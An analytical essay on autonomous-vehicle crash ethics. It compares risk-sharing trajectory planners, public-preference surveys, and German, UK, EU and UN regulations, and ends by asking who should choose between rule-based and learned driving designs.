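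The fleet's designers also have options that the tunnel case lacks, such as waiting behind the cyclist until the lorries have passed, which might make everyone safer but would cause some delay. Krügel and Uhl add that treating everyday traffic as a series of "statistical trolleys" neglects the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. A least-harm rule for trolley cases would put the car nearer the cyclists, because 1.7 is less than 1.8. Someone who accepts that rule in the tunnel could reasonably reject it here, where it puts cyclists at greater risk every year to make other people's journeys safer.

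Bonnefon and his co-authors have therefore shown that designers distribute harm, though many engineers would prefer to deny it. To decide how to distribute it, designers need measurements of risk and a view about what shares are fair, and they cannot get either from verdicts on single crashes.

### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, implement several such views in software. Their planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to every detected road user.

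The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The severities come from a formula, fitted to American crash records, that uses the masses and speeds of the two parties and the angle and point of impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own version because they have no vehicle to protect them. The formula deliberately ignores age and gender.

The planner then rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It might stay behind a cyclist, for example, because overtaking would be too dangerous. Among the acceptable paths, it chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If no path is acceptable, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk. Besides the maximum, four principles determine how much risk costs:

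- The Bayes principle adds a cost for the average risk to everyone, and so favours the lowest total.
- The equality principle adds a cost for differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle adds a cost for the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle subtracts some of the risk to people who helped to create it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. It also assigns motorists a small responsibility because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger to the road.

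In the lane example, the average risk is 0.9 in the centre and 0.85 nearer the cyclist, so the Bayes principle slightly favours moving over. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.2 in the centre and 1.3 nearer the cyclist, so the equality principle strongly favours the centre. The maximin principle favours neither position, because the worst possible injury has a severity of 0.5 in both. This version of maximin compares only severities, whereas Leben's rule compares chances of survival.

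If the Bayes and equality principles had equal weights and responsibility were left out, the planner would stay in the centre. It would move over only if the Bayes principle had more than 22 times the weight of the equality principle. Even with equal weights, equality has far more influence here because the two positions differ much more in equality than in average risk.

Under the responsibility principle, Geisslinger and colleagues intend that the planner should never try to endanger a responsible person for no benefit, but their published formula can reward it for doing so. The formula divides each person's risk by the number of people present when it calculates the average, but does not divide the amount it subtracts for responsibility. Suppose there are three people and one has a responsibility of 0.5. The formula adds a third of her risk and subtracts half of it, so this part of the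 formula rewards the car for putting her in more danger. Dividing both amounts by three would fix the problem. Even then, the car would have to determine whether a pedestrian ran into the road carelessly or because somebody was chasing her, and the researchers acknowledge that it often could not.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, comparing it with a selfish planner that minimised only the AV's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They weighted all the principles equally except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner left the AV with about the same risk as the selfish planner did and lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to those groups fell by more than the AV's risk rose.

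A planner designed to reduce a measure of risk can be expected to do well on that measure. The simulated accidents are a more independent test, and the ethical planner's advantage was smaller there. For people outside the AV, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but they leave it uncertain whether the ethical planner would protect cyclists on a real road.

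### Replies and a successor

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner, in the same journal that published it, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The Bayes and equality principles do conflict in the lane example, where they recommend different positions. A defender could answer that the planner weights the principles to handle such conflicts. But then the moral decision lies in choosing the weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues leave to society.

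The software had been validated only in simulation when TUM (2023) announced plans in February 2023 to test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. Geisslinger later wrote a dissertation on the framework, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and Leben was one of the examiners.

Tolksdorf and colleagues identify a different weakness in the Munich planner, which estimates everyone's risk from the AV's own point of view even though two road users may have very different information about each other. When an AV overtakes a slower car and cuts in front of it, the AV may know exactly how much room there is, while the other driver may not have seen the AV coming out of the blind spot. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the AV will do next.

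The study compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. An egoistic version minimised risk from the AV's perspective, an altruistic version minimised it from the perspectives of others, and a collective version used the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the AV's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the AV.

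The collective version was not always more cautious. When other drivers could easily predict what the AV would do, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars. When they could not, it slowed down and merged behind them. This seems sensible, since a driver who expects a car to merge can react to it. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated drivers did not react to anything the AV did. The experiment shows that the choice of perspective changes a planner's behaviour, but not that a real car could estimate what a stranger expects of it.

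### Where people would put the car

In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to choose an AV's lane position between two other road users by moving it left or right along a scale with 99 steps. The chance of a collision was very small but not zero. It was lowest in the middle and rose more and more steeply towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

On average, people left the AV in the middle when each of the other cars had one passenger, but when one had more, they moved the AV towards the car with fewer. The shift was modest, about two steps for each increase of one in the ratio of passengers. If people cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left the AV in the middle in every case.

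Participants made similar choices when they imagined themselves inside the AV, where moving off centre increased their own chance of dying. When Krügel and Uhl invited some of them back to check that they had understood this, 99 of 108 correctly said that the middle was safest for the AV. The results differ from those of the 2016 surveys by Bonnefon and his co-authors, in which people preferred to own a car that protected its passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. However, participants risked nothing by moving a slider, and the researchers propose repeating the study with participants who lose real money when their car crashes.

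People may also confuse relative risk with absolute risk. CNRS News describes relative risk as how much danger a person faces compared with others if an accident happens, while absolute risk includes how likely an accident is. A buyer might reject an AV that sometimes favours cyclists, even if she would be much safer in it than in her current car.

When the other road user was a cyclist, participants left slightly more room, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. It may have been small because every collision in the survey was equally fatal, whereas a real cyclist is easier to injure than a person in a car. The results therefore provide little evidence about the lane example, in which the difference in severity is the main reason to protect the cyclist.

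*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences, again with no significant difference for cyclists. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) confirms that people's answers depend on the odds. In its four experiments, most participants programmed a car to save five pedestrians rather than its driver, but the risk of injury affected how many did.

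Krügel and Uhl propose training cars on judgments like these instead of using a top-down principle. They appeal to the idea that imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it, and they treat a representative sample's answers as a kind of consensus. But averaging people's answers does not show that everyone affected agreed. If nine drivers would pass close to a cyclist and the cyclist objects, training on all ten answers gives the drivers most of what they want. The sample also judged still pictures that showed how many people were in each vehicle, which a car often cannot detect.

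### Risk and the car that learns

Geisslinger and colleagues accurately call their planner a "top-down ethical framework", since it applies stated principles through a cost function. Goodall counts this as an advantage because investigators can trace and adjust the calculation after a crash. But replacing trolley cases with risk formulas does not avoid Himmelreich's objection. If trolley cases are suspect because they suit a car that applies explicit principles, then a formula with a separate weight for equality is suspect too, because it suits that car even better.

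The idea of risk can be used in more frameworks than the planners can. Developers can use the same weights as penalties when they train a network in simulation. In a mixed design, they can use the maximum acceptable risk to reject dangerous paths from a learned planner. Anyone with the right data can also measure how much harm a fleet does, and to whom, without knowing how its cars make decisions.

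Companies already publish part of this information. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that, in Waymo's data, injuries and property damage are much less frequent than in human driving. But a low overall rate would not reveal a policy like the one in the lane example, which reduces the total while hitting more cyclists. To detect such a policy, a regulator needs separate figures for cyclists, pedestrians, passengers and people in other vehicles, along with how often the cars encounter each group.

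Even with good collision records, a regulator can take a long time to find out which of two fleets poses more risk to cyclists. Suppose one fleet keeps to the centre and another drives nearer to cyclists, and each passes ten million cyclists a year. The expected numbers of collisions are 20 and 30, but such counts typically vary by about five from year to year by chance. In roughly one year in ten, the second fleet would hit no more cyclists than the first. The regulator could learn much faster by measuring the gap each car leaves, since every pass provides a measurement. It would then need a model to estimate collision risk from those gaps, and that model could be wrong.

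The figures also depend on which groups somebody thinks to compare. Goodall imagines cars that leave more room behind heavy vehicles because crashes with them are worse. A larger share of crashes would then involve small, cheap cars, and so perhaps people with low incomes. Statistics that separate cyclists from motorists would not show this.

A planner's own risk estimates have a more basic gap, because they leave out anyone the sensors have missed. Those people would appear in collision records only after the car had hit them.

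Measurements of harm can still help a city choose between frameworks, unlike a verdict on the tunnel case. If a car that learned to drive from data and a rule-based car drive the same streets, and the first injures fewer cyclists without injuring more of anyone else, the city has a strong reason to prefer it. If they do equally well, the city has to decide on other grounds, such as which maker can explain a crash.

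## Dilemma rules in law and the question of who chooses the design

A city rarely chooses a design framework on its own, because national laws and international agreements determine which AVs may use its streets. A few of these laws and agreements include rules for unavoidable crashes, and the wording of those rules affects which frameworks a manufacturer can easily defend.

### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

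Germany adopted its rule in 2021, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. An AV must have a system for avoiding accidents, and Hölzer lists three requirements for that system, using an unofficial translation:

1. Its purpose must be to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different legal interests, such as a life and a piece of property, it must consider how important those interests are and put human life first.
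3. If every alternative harms human life, it must not weigh people further by their personal characteristics.

This wording fits a car that weighs options against each other. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, notes that the trolley problem influenced the report of a German ethics commission that helped prepare the Act. He also refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas, and the three requirements leave Foot's question open. The number of people in danger is not a personal characteristic, so the third requirement does not prohibit a car from hitting one person to spare five. The duty to reduce harm may favour doing so, but none of the requirements mentions numbers.

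The maker of a rule-based car could show a regulator that the car's cost function has no term for age or sex. A learned planner has no such list of terms, so its maker would have to test it, for example by simulating the same emergency twice, once with a man in the road and once with a woman, and comparing the car's paths. If the paths matched in all of 3,000 such pairs, the maker could be 95% confident that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 would differ, at least in similar emergencies. Testing for age would be harder because children move differently from adults, which may give the car a good reason to take another path. The tester would have to separate the effect of that movement from any preference based on age.

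In a mixed design, a written check that ignores age could approve two paths and leave a biased planner to choose between them, so inspecting the check alone would not be enough to rule out bias.

The third requirement also covers only people the system has detected, so a car could comply and still miss more children than adults.

### The UN conditions for swerving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. According to Hölzer, the car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only if the manoeuvre:

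- is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users;
- does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path; and
- does not force a vehicle in the lane it enters to brake unmanageably hard.

If lawmakers applied them everywhere, these conditions would settle some trolley cases without anyone comparing lives. The second condition would forbid a car heading for five people from swerving into a sixth. The tunnel case is less clear, since a wall is not a road user. Swerving is safer for the pedestrian and more dangerous for the passenger. If swerving must be as safe as braking for each of them, the car has to brake. If only their combined safety counts, one death is as bad as the other and the car may do either.

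Each condition is a yes-or-no test of a proposed path. The maker of a rule-based car could write all three into the planner, and the maker of a mixed design could write them into the check. The maker of a purely learned car could only count how often it broke a condition in simulated emergencies. Even with the conditions written in, a planner cannot predict with certainty whether a manoeuvre will cause a collision. The conditions don't set an acceptable level of risk, so somebody has to decide whether a predicted risk of one in 1,000 is low enough, or one in 100,000.

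### Standards for the result

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard covers how well a car drives overall, not whom it should hit in a dilemma. In June 2025 the government planned to start pilot services in spring 2026 and bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

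*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, current version March 2026) covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. By this definition, a fleet that was safer overall than human drivers would not pose an unreasonable risk even if it shifted risk onto cyclists, as in the lane example.

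A maker applying for approval must outline its software architecture, explain how it determines the system's logic and describe how it selected test scenarios. Makers can do this for any design framework, though one company will explain the logic by describing a set of rules and another by describing a training process.

The newest rules come from the United Nations, where a forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the relevant agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.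 The United States belongs to a separate agreement, which lets each country decide how much of a global regulation to adopt. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited the public to comment on the draft, including any conflicts with US safety standards.

The January draft required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

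Any maker could write one, but the evidence would differ. The maker of a rule-based car could include proofs about its planner, while the maker of a learned car would depend on simulations and road records. For a mixed design, the maker would also need evidence that the written check catches the planner's mistakes instead of making the same ones. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering standards body's proposal to clarify the requirements, would have makers explain the root cause of any test collision that involved the system and, if the system had contributed, show what they had done about it. For a learned car, the cause might be too few people pushing bicycles in the training data, and the evidence of a remedy would be fresh tests of a retrained network.

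These standards help much less with dilemmas. Careful drivers seldom face one, and nobody has established whom a competent driver would hit.

### The dispute of 2025

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair think lawmakers should settle the matter. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviews, they write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". The better a policy fits both public preferences and established moral theories, the more strongly they would favour it, and they use human rights to break ties. In their example, the public is divided on whether age should count, and so are the theories, because a Kantian would forbid any distinction by age while a utilitarian would favour people with more years ahead of them. The human right to equality breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age.

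Their proposed rules make reducing risk the overarching principle. Under them, cars should also put humans first, ignore personal characteristics, save the greater number, obey traffic rules, and limit interference and deliberate killing. Saving the greater number can conflict with limiting interference, as in Foot's tram case, where it requires steering towards somebody. Hölzer questions the survey evidence for saving the greater number, but he relies on Bigman and Gray's uncorrected table.

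Paulo and Kirchmair expect designers to program the outcomes of accidents "in a thoughtful, well-informed, and deliberate way". That sounds like top-down design, and they add that regulation must "talk to code". Kirchmair developed this idea with Leon Sütfeld and Joshua Bronson in a paper on how the law treats AVs' choice of path, which they presented at a seminar announced in SAFER's *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They argue that current rules are written in abstract language for human readers, and that engineers can translate this language into numbers in so many ways that the rules barely limit what a car does.

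Germany's priority for human life leaves open how much property damage a car should accept to reduce a risk to life. Suppose the car's planning software assigns a cost of 10 million to a death and 50,000 to wrecking a parked car. It will protect the parked car whenever doing so adds less than a 0.5% chance of killing someone, so it does not really put life first. But if no amount of damage could outweigh a risk to life, the car would crash into parked vehicles to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a death. A sensible limit lies somewhere in between, and manufacturers will choose it if lawmakers do not.

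Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair are right that somebody has to supply the number. But this does not require lawmakers to choose top-down design, because the limit could apply to what the car does. A law could set the highest acceptable added risk of killing someone to save property, and a regulator could measure how often a car with learned behavior exceeded it in simulation.

### Testing the case for braking

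Hölzer thinks cars can avoid most such calculations if braking is the default response in a crash. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the review as a doctoral student and presents the views as his own.

His main argument is that the results of swerving are uncertain. Other road users may react unpredictably, and the car may not have detected all of them. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He adds that braking fits Paulo and Kirchmair's own rules about reducing risk, obeying traffic law and limiting interference. He also argues that the German Act, like Regulation 157, allows a car to swerve only if it can predict the result well enough. This is clear for Regulation 157 but less so for the German Act, whose duty to reduce harm applies to braking as much as to swerving.

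How well the default works depends on speed. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, while the forward distance it covers as it moves sideways grows only in proportion to speed. The table assumes that the car either brakes at 7 metres per second squared or moves 2 metres to the side with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. It ignores reaction time and the need to straighten out afterwards.

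| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 22 mph | 7 metres | 9 metres |
| 45 mph | 29 metres | 18 metres |
| 67 mph | 64 metres | 27 metres |

At 67 mph, a car 40 metres from a fallen motorcyclist could steer around him, but if it only braked, it would hit him at about 41 mph. Braking needs less room at 22 mph, so a braking default is well suited to city streets. On a motorway, the car needs permission to swerve into an empty lane, which Regulation 157 gives. Hölzer can accept this because his recommendation to brake applies only until cars can manage the uncertainties of swerving.

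Hölzer's default also favours some people over others. In the tunnel case, braking kills the pedestrian and spares the passenger. A carmaker's customers are passengers, who may well prefer a car that protects them. A legislator should know that the rule would suit Hölzer's employer, though this does not refute his argument about uncertainty.

### Duties that drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, reaches a similar position from existing traffic law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about his work with colleagues at Ford, he argues that drivers owe each other a duty of care, which they fulfil by obeying traffic laws unless they have to break one to avoid a collision. If a bicycle suddenly enters an AV's lane, the car may cross a double yellow line to avoid it when the oncoming lane is clear. If another driver is coming,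 the car must do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist without involving that driver.

Gerdes thinks this resolves the AV's trolley problem, because the car never has to compare how badly different people might be hurt. It deals only with the person who created the conflict and still owes that person care. Like Lawlor's safe spaces, the principle lets people who follow the rules know what to expect.

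The duty-of-care approach works best when one road user has caused the danger. Gerdes acknowledges that a collision can also follow a mechanical failure. Suppose an AV's brakes fail as it approaches a junction where people are lawfully crossing on both sides. The car has created the conflict, and whichever way it steers, it will hit someone who has done nothing wrong. The duty of care forbids both options and does not rank them. Maintenance and backup brakes can make such cases rare, but the law would still need another principle to determine where the car should steer.

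Gerdes says engineers can reduce much of the duty to simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a prudent speed, and give them to whoever programs the car. His approach rejects trolley-style comparisons of lives but still leads naturally to top-down design. This counts against the idea that trolley cases in particular draw people towards it. Anyone who starts from stated principles, including legal ones, may picture a car that applies them.

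### Settling how safe a car must be

Lundgren (2020) argues in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* that policymakers should give dilemmas lower priority and first decide how safe AVs must be, since crash rules will hardly matter if the cars are too dangerous to allow. Safety requirements could also save more people, because only some crashes involve a meaningful choice.

Lundgren first asks what "safe" means. Roundabouts have more accidents than four-way crossings, but the accidents are usually milder, so a country that counts all accidents will build different junctions from one that counts deaths and serious injuries. He then asks what AVs should be compared with. He cites figures attributing about 93% of American accidents to human error, much of it involving alcohol, speeding or distraction. Alcohol locks and speed limiters could prevent many of these crashes, so an AV that is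 safer than today's drivers might still be more dangerous than a human-driven car with these devices.

Safety is also hard to measure. According to a calculation that Lundgren cites, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 200 million driverless miles that Waymo announced in 2026 would not be enough. Injuries are more common than deaths and so provide evidence sooner, but a major software update may make earlier miles less informative, whether the company has retrained a network or rewritten a rule.

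Lundgren makes a good case for the order of priority. But legislators who set a safety requirement would also have to discuss how to distribute risk fairly, because a limit on total deaths does not determine who bears the harm.

### A moral problem or a political one

Himmelreich also objects to trolley cases on political grounds. People disagree deeply about what a car should do in a dilemma, and he doubts that any moral theory will win them over. In a trolley case, one person makes a choice, but a society with many moral views needs "a kind of compromise".

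Keeling agrees that an answer needs broad acceptance, but he sees no reason why moral arguments could not achieve it. Most people accept laws against theft and murder partly because those acts are wrong. He also denies that acceptance is enough. If the right answer depended only on combining everyone's preferences, a public that wanted something immoral would make it right.

Nearly everyone condemns murder, but people disagree about when a car should swerve, so the comparison with murder misses the main difficulty. Himmelreich can also call for compromise without committing himself to a formula for adding up preferences. But Keeling is right that a rule's popularity is not enough to justify it. If most voters wanted cars to spare members of their own ethnic group first, legislators would have a strong reason to refuse.

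In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez develop the political view further into what they call political minimalism. On their account, a moral question, such as the one a driver faces when the brakes fail, is about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter for their own sake. A political question, such as the one a parliament faces when regulating AVs, is about what we should do, given our shared ends and the means available.

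They amend Himmelreich's position in two ways. He emphasises ordinary traffic, but they think emergencies need political answers too, since a rule for emergencies also applies to thousands of cars. They also want legislators to look to the community's general ends, such as safety or freedom, instead of adding up preferences about cars. Legislators must then consider citizens' moral views as facts, but those views don't determine the answer. A parliament might, for example, give priority to pedestrians because they are more vulnerable and everyone walks at some time.

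This explains how a parliament could act before philosophers agree. However, Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues leave open how to discover and rank a community's ends, which they regard as mainly an empirical matter. Much of the disagreement that worries Himmelreich would return at that stage, because people who disagree about swerving may also disagree about how to weigh freedom against lives. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also make it hard to object politically when a community's ends are unjust. They allow moral criticism of such a community but do not make it part of the legislator's job, even though people outside the majority would need legislators to make that criticism.

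### Who chooses the framework

The same dispute applies to the choice of framework. Himmelreich observes that some manufacturers may program how a car approaches a crosswalk while others let it learn, and that some methods will probably be safer than others. He considers three ways to spread the safer methods: regulation, which restricts companies' freedom; data sharing, which puts privacy and trade secrets at risk; and consumer choice, which he expects to be the least safe because buyers also care about things other than safety.

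Consumer choice is even less suitable for choosing a framework than for choosing a car. A passenger who hails a robotaxi cannot easily tell whether its planner is learned, and the pedestrian it passes is not a customer. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also oppose letting buyers choose more or less altruistic algorithms, and would treat all the AVs in a territory as one fleet under common rules.

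Data sharing could help with either framework. If one company published recordings of its near misses, a second could train a network on them and a third could use them to write a better rule. The company training a network would probably gain more, since it builds its system from recordings, although they might be less useful if its cars had different sensors. Sharing would make both kinds of car safer, but it would not settle which kind a city should allow.

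Regulators can choose a framework without meaning to, through the evidence they demand. Suppose they require proof that a car's planner will never select a path into a lane it has detected as occupied. A maker can prove this about a check written in code, but probably not about a large neural network, so the requirement would exclude cars with purely learned planners. If regulators instead accept a failure rate of one in 10,000 emergencies, such cars may qualify.

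Parliaments could also make the choice openly. Suppose a purely learned fleet would injure 80 people a year and a mixed fleet would injure 90, but only the maker of the mixed fleet could show victims a rule that explained what the car did. A manufacturer might decide based on cost and a passenger based on the fare, but a parliament could ask the people at risk, including those who never ride in an AV, whether such explanations are worth ten more injuries a year.
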